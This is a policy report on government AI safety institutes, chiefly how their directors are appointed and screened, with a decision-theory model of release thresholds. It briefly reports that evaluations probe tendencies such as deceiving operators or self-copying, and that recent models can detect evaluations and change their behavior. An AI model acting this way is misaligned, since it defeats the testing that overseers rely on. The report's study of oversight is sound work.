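# Selecting and screening leaders of AI evaluation and safety institutes

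## What AI safety institutes do and what their directors decide

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for risks to public safety or national security. Britain set up the first in November 2023, the United States announced its own at about the same time, and Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and France have followed. Depending on the country, a minister, a department secretary or the president's office chooses the institute's director. These appointers can rarely check the technical work, so they care what kind of person they put in charge. In particular, they want to know how much weight a candidate gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals.

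### Names, money and members

The British government built the AI Safety Institute out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, with a new criminal misuse team and closer ties to the national security community, according to the announcement in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has over 100 technical staff.

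The American center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The center was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. In this report, "the US center" refers to the organization under all three names.

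How much the new names changed is debatable. SSTI reported that when the US center became CAISI, its priorities also shifted so that it could serve as industry's main point of contact in government. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who had worked at the US center for most of its first year, saw the British change as only branding in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025). He also said that Congress had never authorized or funded the US center, so it relied on what he called "couch change" left over in the Commerce Department's budget.

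AI safety institutes' budgets are still small. The US center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's funding, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In Britain, DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to maintain current operations.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members did not need to have a full testing body. The EU, for example, takes part through its AI Office, which is mainly an enforcement agency. Canada's institute has the same acronym, CAISI, as the US center.

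### What a model evaluation is

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined evaluations as "thorough assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties" and listed four kinds. These cover a system's capacity to help a person do harm, for instance with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon; damage to society, such as manipulation or discrimination; the strength of the system's safeguards; and any tendency that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

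Testers get access to a model, often before its release, and set it tasks. For cyber risk, they test whether it can find software flaws and write working attacks, alone or with a human expert's help. They also attack the model's safeguards with prompts designed to make it ignore its rules, and run uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists projects of all these kinds.

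The institutes usually produce comparisons. For example, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Someone still has to judge whether a finding like that means the model would make a serious attack more likely, and the finding itself may be unreliable. The UK government warned at the outset that evaluators can underestimate what a system can do, and that tests may not find the limits of its capabilities. A newer problem is that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behavior during it (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). A clean result may therefore mean a harmless model or a poor test, and the director is ultimately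 responsible for the institute's judgment about which it is.

### Who can compel access or stop a release

Under its founding paper, Britain's institute was not to be a regulator, certify any system as safe or bear responsibility for release decisions. Three years later, no law had changed that. Britain still had no comprehensive AI statute and no government bill in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. A backbencher had introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, without government support. When ministers announced new AI security plans that October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

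The UK institute tests the models that companies agree to share with it. That access has not been continuous. In October 2026, ITPro reported that the institute "once again" had access to major American models before their release.

The US center also depends on agreements. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release (Digital Watch, *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*). Its earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The director therefore works under terms that the appointer has already helped shape.

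Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second channel and does not name the US center. The order provides for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The framework is voluntary, and section 3(c) rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. NIST's director has a consulting role on behalf of the Commerce Secretary, and the center keeps the unclassified evaluations.

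The EU AI Office, by contrast, is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents from a developer (Article 91), evaluate a model itself and require access to it, including to source code (Article 92), and ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). From August 2, 2026, it can fine a developer who refuses up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

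A developer still does not need a licence or any other permission from the AI Office to put a model on the market, and the strongest powers apply after that. Those powers belong to the Commission, which acts through the Office, so a head of the Office who wanted a model withdrawn would have to persuade the Commission.

Rost uses a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens that helps distinguish these arrangements. Under this test, an overseer must be able to see what the overseen party does, make it explain itself, and impose consequences. The AI Office has the legal power to do all three. The British and American institutes can see what companies do only as long as the companies allow it, and can only hope that someone else will impose consequences.

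### What directors decide without legal power

The director of an advisory institute still has a good deal to decide. Most of what a government knows about a new model's dangers may come through this one office, and the director has a say at each stage.

A director first decides what to test, within limits set by whoever appoints them. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US center is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The UK institute's original remit also covered loss of control and harm to society. Directors still have room to choose within these limits, and their choices affect which dangers come to light, since a risk that nobody tests for produces no alarming results. A small budget makes each choice matter more, because staff who are testing one company's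 model can't test another's at the same time. Two of the US center's evaluations in 2026 were of Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which fits its instructions to assess adversaries' systems but leaves less staff time for other tests.

Directors also decide how to word their institute's conclusions. In late November 2026 the UK institute's two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI systems that build their successors. Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee: "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Other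 directors with the same evidence could have led with the uncertainty and put the warning later in the letter, or left out "highly". Those versions would also have been accurate, but they would have affected a prime minister differently.

A director has only partial control over what the institute publishes. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is public because Burnham asked for it to be, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The US center, by contrast, had stopped publishing its reports by August 2026, and Congress wanted to know why.

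Last, the director decides whom to warn about a worrying result, and how early. Telling only the developer keeps relations good, and the developer may fix the problem before release. Warning a minister, the security services, an allied institute or the public puts pressure on the developer, which may then refuse the institute access next time.

Companies have their own reasons to care what a director writes. Reich argued that voluntary testing suits them because they can truthfully say that someone else tests their systems, and because it may protect them if something goes wrong later. He also worried that people would treat the institute's tests as a safety certificate, which they were not. An institute that cannot stop a release can still give or deny a company some respectability, so its director has some influence.

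### The appointment as delegation

The standard description of this relationship in economics and political science is that a principal, here the appointer, delegates a task to an agent, here the director, who knows more or will come to know more. The appointer first picks the director and sets the director's discretion, meaning the range of decisions the director may make without asking. The director learns what the tests showed and how far to trust them, which the appointer does not know, and then acts. The appointer sees the action and perhaps, much later, some of its consequences.

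Results are a poor guide to a director's judgment because some mistakes stay hidden. If a director approves a dangerous model, the appointer may find out when it causes harm, but if the director holds back a safe one, nobody sees that its release would have been harmless, and the mistake can pass for prudence indefinitely. The results that do become visible can take a long time to appear, so appointers have reason to learn a director's preferences beforehand.

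### Safety preference as a threshold

A person's safety preference is how heavily they weigh the harm of releasing a dangerous model against the loss from holding back a safe one. A little arithmetic makes this exact. Write *q* for the director's probability that the model is dangerous, *H* for the harm if a dangerous model goes out, and *D* for the loss from needless delay if the model was safe all along. Count both correct decisions as costing nothing. Releasing then has an expected cost of *qH*, and holding back has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*D*. The director should hold the model back when

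*qH* > (1 − *q*)*D*, which rearranges to *q* > *D*/(*D* + *H*).

The threshold for holding back depends only on the ratio of *H* to *D*. Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad has a ratio of 1:1 and holds back when danger is more likely than not. At 4:1 the threshold is a one-in-five chance of danger, and at 19:1 it is one in twenty. The rule is standard statistical decision theory, but applying it to the head of an AI institute is an extrapolation, and real directors have more than two options.

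| Ratio *H*:*D* | Threshold | *q* = 0.03 | *q* = 0.10 | *q* = 0.30 | *q* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.50 | release | release | release | hold |
| 4:1 | 0.20 | release | release | hold | hold |
| 19:1 | 0.05 | release | hold | hold | hold |

In the outer columns, where the evidence is strong either way, all three directors do the same thing. They differ only on the doubtful models. An appointer with a ratio of 4:1 who hires a director at 19:1 will disagree with that director about every model whose probability of danger lies between 0.05 and 0.20, even if they have read the same reports. The director's bias, written *b*, is the gap between the strictness the director wants and the strictness the appointer would want with the same information. One way to measure it is the distance between the two thresholds, here 0.15. Bias in this sense is not a fault, since the stricter person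 may well be right.

What does "hold back" mean for an institute that cannot hold anything back? Roughly, a warning strong enough that a company or a minister may act on it. Suppose they act with probability *p*. Then the benefit and the cost of warning both shrink by the same factor, and the threshold stays where it was. But a warning can also cost the institute something, such as a company's goodwill or a minister's patience. Call that cost *k*. The director now warns only when

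*p*[*qH* − (1 − *q*)*D*] > *k*, or *q* > (*D* + *k*/*p*)/(*D* + *H*).

If a director with *H* = 4 and *D* = 1 thinks a warning has an even chance of working and puts the downside of issuing it at a quarter of *D*, the probability of danger that justifies a warning rises from 0.20 to 0.30. The director therefore says nothing about a model with a one-in-four chance of being dangerous. To outsiders, this silence looks like less concern for safety, and it is more misleading at weaker institutes.

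### Preference, belief, competence and loyalty

Beliefs create the same difficulty. A director with a ratio of 4:1 who puts the danger at 0.3 holds the model back, and so does a director with a ratio of 19:1 who puts it at 0.1. The first is more alarmed by this model, while the second is more averse to risk in general. The appointer sees two identical decisions and cannot tell from them how each director would act next time. If both put the danger of the next model at 0.1, only the second would hold it back.

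If the appointer knew *q*, they could infer much more from a decision. Holding back at *q* = 0.1 implies a ratio above 9:1, because a lower ratio would have favored release. Holding back at *q* = 0.3 implies only a ratio above 7:3. But only the director knows *q*, and a director who wants a particular outcome can misstate it.

Competence, by contrast, concerns how accurate *q* is. Suppose two directors both have a ratio of 4:1, and a thorough evaluation of a model would support a *q* of 0.3. One director's team gets the model to show what it can do, so that director arrives at 0.3 and holds the model back. The other's team misses half of the model's abilities, so that director arrives at 0.1 and allows the release. The second director looks reckless but is only badly informed. Replacing that person with someone who cares more about safety might help by accident, since a stricter threshold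 makes up for some missed danger, but it would also cause more needless delay with every safe model.

Political loyalty, finally, is a willingness to follow the appointer's wishes instead of one's own judgment. A loyal director whose own ratio is 19:1, serving a minister whose ratio is 4:1, will release a model at *q* = 0.1, as the minister would. An appointer may like that, since loyalty removes the effects of bias without anyone having to change their mind. But it also hides the bias, because a director's record under one minister mostly shows what that minister wanted. The next minister will misjudge the director by reading that record as evidence of the director's own views.

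## How governments appoint the directors

The US and UK governments choose who runs the US center and the UK institute without a vote by legislators. They can fill director and senior staff posts in five ways. A cabinet secretary can pick someone the White House will accept, a civil service panel can run a competition, a minister can appoint someone directly, an official can step in as acting or interim head, or an outside employer can lend one of its people. These routes differ mainly in who can block a candidate and how much screening the candidate gets before appointment.

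### A cabinet secretary's choice

Congress created many US agency heads' offices by statute, and the statute usually specifies who appoints them and whether the Senate must confirm them. Congress never created the US center, so its director's post has no such rules, and the Commerce Secretary can fill it much like other senior political jobs in the department. The department normally chooses a candidate first. The White House personnel office then reviews the candidate's background and politics, ethics lawyers review the candidate's finances, and security officials decide on access to classified material.

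The White House can stop this process at any point. In April 2026 it reportedly did so after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had been chosen, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

By contrast, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, straight from the White House in February 2024. Kelly had been a special assistant to President Biden for economic policy and had worked on the domestic parts of his executive order on AI, which gave the new institute its first tasks. Clearance was presumably a formality, since three senior White House officials praised her in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. One of them, the economic adviser Lael Brainard, said she was delighted that Kelly would "continue to advance the President's agenda on AI".

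Kelly was a lawyer by training. Raimondo gave the technical programs to Elham Tabassi, who became chief technology officer. Tabassi was a senior NIST scientist who had led work on the agency's AI risk framework. Pairing a politically trusted leader with a technical expert is one way to avoid having to find both qualities in a single candidate.

Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reported that Kelly negotiated the first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and left in February 2025, about two weeks after the change of president. Reich believed that Kelly and the few others who left then did so voluntarily.

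The center then went about 14 months without a permanent director. Throughout that time, its parent agency, NIST, also had only an acting head, Craig Burkhardt. He was a White House appointee who, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Craig Burkhardt*, was filling in until a NIST director took office.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall as director of CAISI. A spokesman said he would bring "the scientific leadership needed" for America to lead the world in evaluating frontier models (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall has a doctorate in neuroscience and had spent most of his career managing government science. He had held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, then became a vice president of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for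 the government. Just before the appointment he was advising the deputy secretary of commerce, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet 2026). The department therefore knew him well and knew that he had already served Trump.

In June, after the department put export controls on Anthropic, Fall talked with the company's executives about restoring access to two of its models, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* On July 20, three months after his appointment, the department confirmed his resignation.

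Why Fall left is still unclear. The department gave no reason and the White House declined to comment, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. In Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said that the appointment had always been temporary and that the new head of NIST had spent several weeks reviewing candidates. But the department's April statement called Fall "the next Director" and did not mention a temporary arrangement.

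Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, gave a different account in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Khanna (2026) cited public reports that the White House had abruptly ousted both Burns and Fall, and asked for the justification. If those reports are right, the White House removed two heads of the center in about three months. By the Commerce official's account, the department deliberately put a stopgap in charge at a busy time. Fall had little job security under either account.

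It is a little unclear who appointed Fall. Around the time of the appointment, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays this from a Commerce official's account to The Information. A candidate for the job now has to satisfy both the secretary who signs the appointment and the White House officials who share control of the work.

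### Acting and interim heads

The quickest way to fill a vacant post is to appoint someone who already holds another one. This needs no search and little new vetting, and the appointer can reverse it without firing anybody. After Fall left, the department made Arvind Raman acting director. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had become director of NIST only three weeks earlier. According to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026), he continued to run both organizations.

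Raman was the first head of the center to have been confirmed by the Senate, but senators had confirmed him in May as NIST director and did not vote separately on whether he should also run AI testing.

In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. The Associated Press found the post still unfilled in November, and no one had been appointed by early December. Federal law limits how long an acting official can fill a vacancy in a Senate-confirmed office, but the center's director doesn't require Senate confirmation. The center had a settled director for about three of the 22 months after Kelly left, or for almost none of them if Fall's appointment really was temporary.

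Britain has used the same route. In autumn 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director of the UK institute. The institute confirmed the change only after a journalist asked about it, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. He stayed for most of a year, through what the institute later called a period of rapid growth, then returned to GCHQ.

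An interim director may act more freely than a permanent one because they have less to lose in the post. But Beaumont had an old employer to return to, and someone in that position has reason to care what that employer thinks. To predict an interim director's decisions, an appointer would need to know about both the interim post and the job the director may return to.

### Competition and ministerial choice in Britain

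Most British civil servants get their jobs through a competition, which by law must be fair, open and decided on merit. An independent commission polices the rule. The department advertises the post, and a panel shortlists and interviews candidates, then ranks those it considers good enough. For senior jobs, a minister can comment on the job description and meet the shortlisted candidates, but may not simply substitute a favorite. Departments can make short-term appointments and take staff on loan without a competition, and can also move existing officials between posts.

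Ministers can make direct appointments without advertising the role or convening a selection panel. They use them for advisers, envoys and the chairs of task forces, usually when they want a particular person quickly. The main checks are the prospect of bad publicity and the department's own inquiries into the candidate's interests.

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government made Ian Hogarth chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which grew into the UK's AI Safety Institute. Hogarth was a technology founder and investor with stakes in dozens of AI companies, including Anthropic. To manage conflicts of interest, he agreed with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or make safety software for them.

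Selling shares removes one reason to go easy on a company, but it doesn't change a person's friendships, opinions or prospects of a future career in the industry. Ministers knew Hogarth's views on risk when they chose him, because two months earlier he had published a long essay in the Financial Times arguing for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI".

A chair gives a body like this direction and standing, while a director runs it day to day. The founding director was Oliver Ilott, a civil servant who had headed the prime minister's domestic private office. After about two years, he was promoted to oversee AI policy across the department. In August 2026 he moved to the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet to lead the AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). He is still close to the center of government, where he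 can help or hinder his successors.

The present director, Henry de Zoete, has both backgrounds. He advised the government on AI for years and helped set up the institute. He also founded Look After My Bills, a startup that went through the Silicon Valley accelerator Y Combinator. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported his appointment in August 2026 but did not explain how the government chose him.

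Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. Of these people, he comes closest to being a career manager who rose through the institute. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the original task force and later led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams. Before that, he worked on the government's COVID-19 response and on a scheme to house Ukrainian refugees.

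The following month, the government announced that Jade Leung would become the institute's vice-chair. For personal reasons, Leung was giving up full-time jobs as the institute's chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) did not mention a competition. It disclosed that Leung would also take up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

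### Loans from outside employers

Governments can also borrow people from other employers. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a US law, lets a university or eligible nonprofit lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension. The agency and the employer agree on the duties and on who pays, and the employee normally goes back afterwards. Ordinary for-profit companies can't lend staff under this law.

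Reich joined the US center on loan from Stanford, which paid his salary. He joked that one of his chief qualifications was that he "didn't cost the government anything", and said that colleagues from other countries found the arrangement baffling. The center was funded with leftover money, so the arrangement was an obvious way to get senior people. Reich used his sabbatical for the job and left in January 2025, partly to spend the rest of it on other projects.

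The objection is that whoever pays may also have views on policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described how Jason Matheny, a White House technology adviser, used the same law to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from a Georgetown University research center that Matheny had founded. Both men had ties to a nonprofit whose funder was also a major investor in Anthropic, and critics saw a conflict of interest. The documents show how Buchanan was hired, but it is much harder to establish whether the funding changed any advice, because a shared outlook would have led to the same advice without it.

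Neither the US center nor the UK institute has yet had a director on formal loan from a university or company. Such a loan would be awkward because the director deals with AI companies constantly, and many universities depend on those companies for research money and jobs for their graduates.

### Other countries

The European Commission chose one of its own long-serving officials, Lucilla Sioli, to head the EU AI Office from June 2024. She already ran the Commission's directorate for AI and digital industry. For jobs at this level, the Commission interviews candidates and makes the appointment itself, and the European Parliament has no vote.

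Asian governments have searched more widely for directors, perhaps because they placed their institutes in research bodies rather than ministries. Japan chose Akiko Murakami, a former IBM researcher who was working for the insurer Sompo Japan. South Korea put its institute inside a state electronics laboratory, under Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security. Lam Kwok Yan, a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University, heads Singapore's institute, which is based there.

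Canada's institute belongs to the federal industry department, but two academics, Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot, direct the associated research program at CIFAR, a research organization. Australia's institute, led by Kate Conroy, is also part of that country's industry department.

### What governments say they are looking for

The table covers the American and British appointments. It leaves out Burns, who lasted only a few days.

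| Person | Post and start | Route | Previous career | Stated reasons | Time in post by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | US director, February 2024 | Commerce Secretary's choice | Lawyer, White House economic adviser | Work on the AI executive order, coalition-building, understanding of AI's effects on people and business | 1 year |
| Chris Fall | US director, April 2026 | Commerce Department's choice | Government science manager, MITRE | Scientific leadership | 3 months |
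| Arvind Raman | US acting director, July 2026 | Acting, as head of NIST | Dean of engineering at Purdue | None beyond the NIST post | 4½ months so far |
| Ian Hogarth | UK chair, June 2023 | Direct ministerial appointment | Technology founder and investor | AI expertise, business experience | More than 2 years |
| Oliver Ilott | UK director, 2023 | Civil servant from Downing Street | Prime minister's private office | Experience across government | About 2 years |
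| Adam Beaumont | UK interim director, autumn 2025 | Interim | GCHQ chief AI officer | Running an AI research lab, public-private partnerships, crisis leadership, security advice | Most of a year |
| Henry de Zoete | UK director, August 2026 | Not stated | Government adviser, startup founder | Advisory work, role in founding the institute, startup | 4 months so far |
| Nate Burnikell | UK chief strategy officer, August 2026 | Civil servant from inside the institute | Civil service, institute research management | Government posts, leading research teams | 4 months so far |
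| Jade Leung | UK vice-chair, September 2026 | Government appointment, no competition mentioned | Institute's chief technology officer, prime minister's adviser | Knowledge and skill, experience in AI safety and security | 2 months so far |

Excluding Raman, the stated reasons include government experience for six of the eight people and technical or scientific work for five. They include business experience for two, Hogarth and de Zoete, and Beaumont's partnerships with companies might count as a third case. These counts are rough because some reasons come from official biographies and press reports rather than a formal list of criteria.

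In giving their reasons for these appointments, officials did not say how the person would weigh a dangerous release against a needless delay. Raimondo spoke of the need to "mitigate the risks" of AI, and the British AI minister praised Leung's experience in AI safety, but people with very different thresholds for opposing a release could fit both descriptions. Officials may have asked about this in private. They would also have a good reason not to publish the answer, because companies could complain about a director's threshold before the first test.

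The directors' previous careers may be more informative than the announcements. Seven of the nine had already worked for the government that appointed them, several close to a president or prime minister, so the people who appointed them had seen them at work or trusted someone who had. Only Hogarth and Raman came from outside, but Hogarth had published his views and the Senate had vetted Raman.

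### Loyalty and competence

Choosing familiar people does harm if better-qualified strangers lose out. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), the political scientist David Lewis looked for such harm in US government programs. President George W. Bush's budget office had graded hundreds of programs from 0 to 100, using a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool. Results counted for half of the grade, a program's purpose and its management for a fifth each, and strategic planning for a tenth. Lewis matched each program with the head of the bureau that ran it, then compared the grades of programs under political appointees with those of programs under career civil servants, allowing for other differences between the programs and agencies.

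Programs under political appointees got systematically lower grades than those under career managers. The appointees had more education and more management experience in business and nonprofits, but these advantages were not associated with better grades. Experience in the bureau and time in the job were, and the career managers had more of both.

Gallo and Lewis (2012) found in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* that programs did worse under appointees who came from the president's campaign or party than under other appointees. This distinction matters for Kelly and Fall, who were political choices but had relevant careers and were not simply being rewarded for campaign work.

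The grades may not support a strong conclusion, for several reasons. The budget office belonged to the White House, so politics may have affected its scoring, although a bias in favor of the president's own appointees would have made the gap look smaller. Presidents may send appointees to the programs that are in most trouble, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that. Career managers may have been better at filling in the questionnaire. A president who appoints a loyal manager wants a program to change direction, which the grades were not designed to reward.

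Lewis studied established programs, not small testing bodies in a field that changes every few months, so applying his findings to AI institutes is an extrapolation. But his results on experience and time in the job are a bad sign for the US center, where no director has served for much more than a year. By the same standard, Burnikell looks like a strong appointment.

The terms introduced earlier help show when an appointer should accept a less loyal but more competent director. Suppose that 20 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that the appointer thinks a dangerous release is four times as bad as a needless delay. A loyal director with a weak team catches 12 of the dangerous models and delays 8 of the safe ones. Counting 4 for each of the 8 dangerous models missed and 1 for each of the 8 safe models delayed, the appointer's total loss is 8 × 4 + 8 × 1 = 40.

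An expert who is too strict for the appointer's taste catches 18 of the dangerous models but wrongly holds back 20 safe ones. With each missed dangerous model counted as 4 and each safe model held back as 1, the errors total 2 × 4 + 20 × 1 = 28, so the appointer is better off with the expert despite the disagreement. The loyal director would be the better choice only if the expert held back more than 32 safe models. The figures are invented, but they illustrate that the better choice depends on the size of the expert's bias, which the appointer doesn't know.

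### Putting the center in statute

Some members of Congress want to give the US center a legal basis. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for making it a permanent unit of NIST, as MeriTalk reported. Two 2024 bills with similar aims, the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act and the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act, would have had the head of NIST establish the center, but neither became law.

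A permanent center would be harder to close, but its director could be just as easy to replace. If a statute left the appointment to NIST or the Commerce Secretary, the White House could keep blocking and removing people. Congress would have to add provisions such as required qualifications, limits on dismissal or a Senate vote to change who gets the job.

Senate confirmation can be slow and contentious, as it has been at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose last confirmed director left in January 2025. Several senators opposed Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey. Rick Scott of Florida reportedly blocked him because the Department of Homeland Security had canceled a Coast Guard contract with a Florida shipyard, a dispute unrelated to Plankey's fitness for the job. The White House withdrew the nomination in April 2026 and did not nominate a new candidate, Michael LoSapio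 of the software company Palantir, until November, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir’s LoSapio to Lead CISA*.

An administration that is undecided about what it wants from an agency can leave the top job empty whether or not the Senate must confirm the director. A post that requires Senate confirmation was vacant for nearly two years, and the US center, where the Senate has no say, lacked a permanent director for most of the same period.

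For now, Congress can mostly only ask questions. Khanna wrote to Lutnick and gave him until September 1 to explain the departures of Burns and Fall, but a letter from a member of the minority party has no legal force. Senate confirmation would let senators publicly question a candidate before the appointment about what evidence would justify a warning and whom the candidate would tell.

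## What an appointer can learn about a candidate's safety preferences

Governments screen candidates for senior posts with seven common tools: the published record, past employers, an interview, references, security vetting, financial disclosure and a trial period as interim head. They developed most of these to catch incompetence, corruption or disloyalty. To learn how likely danger must be before a candidate would hold a model back, an appointer must rely on tools meant for other purposes.

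### The screening tools

A candidate's papers, essays, testimony and interviews are good evidence of competence and usually of belief, because people who write about AI tend to say how dangerous they think it is. They rarely say how much delay they would accept to avoid the danger, which is what an appointer needs to know about their preferences. In his essay on "God-like AI", Hogarth came closer than most by asking for a slowdown, which implies that he accepts some of its drawbacks.

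Many candidates have hardly any public record. Beaumont came from an intelligence agency, and Ilott and Burnikell were civil servants, who are supposed to keep their opinions on policy to themselves. Ambitious people can also keep their record thin on purpose. In 1987 the US Senate rejected Robert Bork for the Supreme Court after hearings that focused on his many writings. Three years later President George H. W. Bush chose David Souter, who had written little on the most disputed questions. The Senate confirmed Souter by 90 votes to 9. He disappointed conservatives by voting mostly with the court's liberals.

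A candidate's past employers are also better evidence of competence than of safety preferences. A large AI company employs people who want to release models faster and people who want to slow down, so having worked there doesn't show which a candidate favors. The reason someone left a job may reveal more, but the appointer seldom hears both the candidate's and the employer's accounts. Appointers may still infer preferences from past employers, as the White House perhaps did when it blocked Burns, who had worked at Anthropic.

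The big advantage of an interview over a record of real decisions is that the appointer can make up a case and supply *q*, the probability of danger. Suppose a candidate would release a model with a 3 percent chance of being dangerous but hold back one with a 10 percent chance. The candidate's threshold then lies between the two, so the ratio of *H* to *D* is between 9:1 and about 32:1.

The weakness is that a candidate who has guessed the minister's threshold can recite it, and research on job interviews shows that many applicants shade their answers. Interviews are more reliable for judging competence, provided every candidate gets the same questions and the panel scores the answers on the same scale. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang, Berry and colleagues, 2022) put the average correlation between such structured interviews and later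 job performance at 0.42, the highest of any method it compared, against 0.19 for unstructured interviews. The underlying studies mostly measured performance by supervisors' ratings, so the figures don't show whether an employee would make the choices the supervisor would have made.

References mostly cover competence and temperament. The candidate usually picks the referees, and because AI safety is a small field, many of them will share the candidate's outlook and think it normal. The most useful referee would be a colleague who once argued with the candidate about whether to release a model or publish a finding. Few candidates would volunteer that name, so the appointer would have to look for it.

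Security vetting measures whether a person can keep secrets and resist pressure. American investigators apply 13 guidelines, including ones on allegiance to the country, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and the handling of protected information. Vetting tests loyalty to the state, so a minister who wants personal or party loyalty learns little from it. An appointer learns even less about safety preference, since directors with ratios of 1:1 and 19:1 can both get a clearance. Vetting also shrinks the pool of candidates, because many AI researchers have foreign relatives or collaborators.

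Financial disclosures show an appointer who might gain from going easy on a company. Senior US officials must list their assets, debts, outside positions and recent sources of income, and a criminal statute bars them from working on matters that would affect their own finances. But shareholdings don't reliably predict how strict a person will be, and the forms can't cover future jobs. Paul Christiano, the US center's head of AI safety from 2024 to 2026, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). No form he filed in 2024 could have shown this. There is no sign that the prospect affected his work, but disclosure has the same gap for anyone who moves between testers and companies.

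A trial period as interim head is the only tool that shows the candidate making real decisions in the job. It is very good for judging competence and good for judging loyalty. It may reveal little about safety preferences, because models of doubtful safety may be rare. Suppose an institute tests eight models in six months, and each has a one-in-ten chance of falling in the range where the appointer and the interim head would disagree. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 percent. An interim head who wants the permanent job also has a strong incentive to decide that case as the appointer would. The decisions of one who doesn't want it, such as Beaumont, who went back to GCHQ, are better evidence of their own preferences, but the appointer won't be hiring them.

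### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of these tools in numbers. It tells the appointer how far to revise a probability after a piece of evidence. Write *S* for "the candidate shares the appointer's preferences". Then

P(*S* | pass) = P(pass | *S*) P(*S*) / [P(pass | *S*) P(*S*) + P(pass | not *S*) P(not *S*)].

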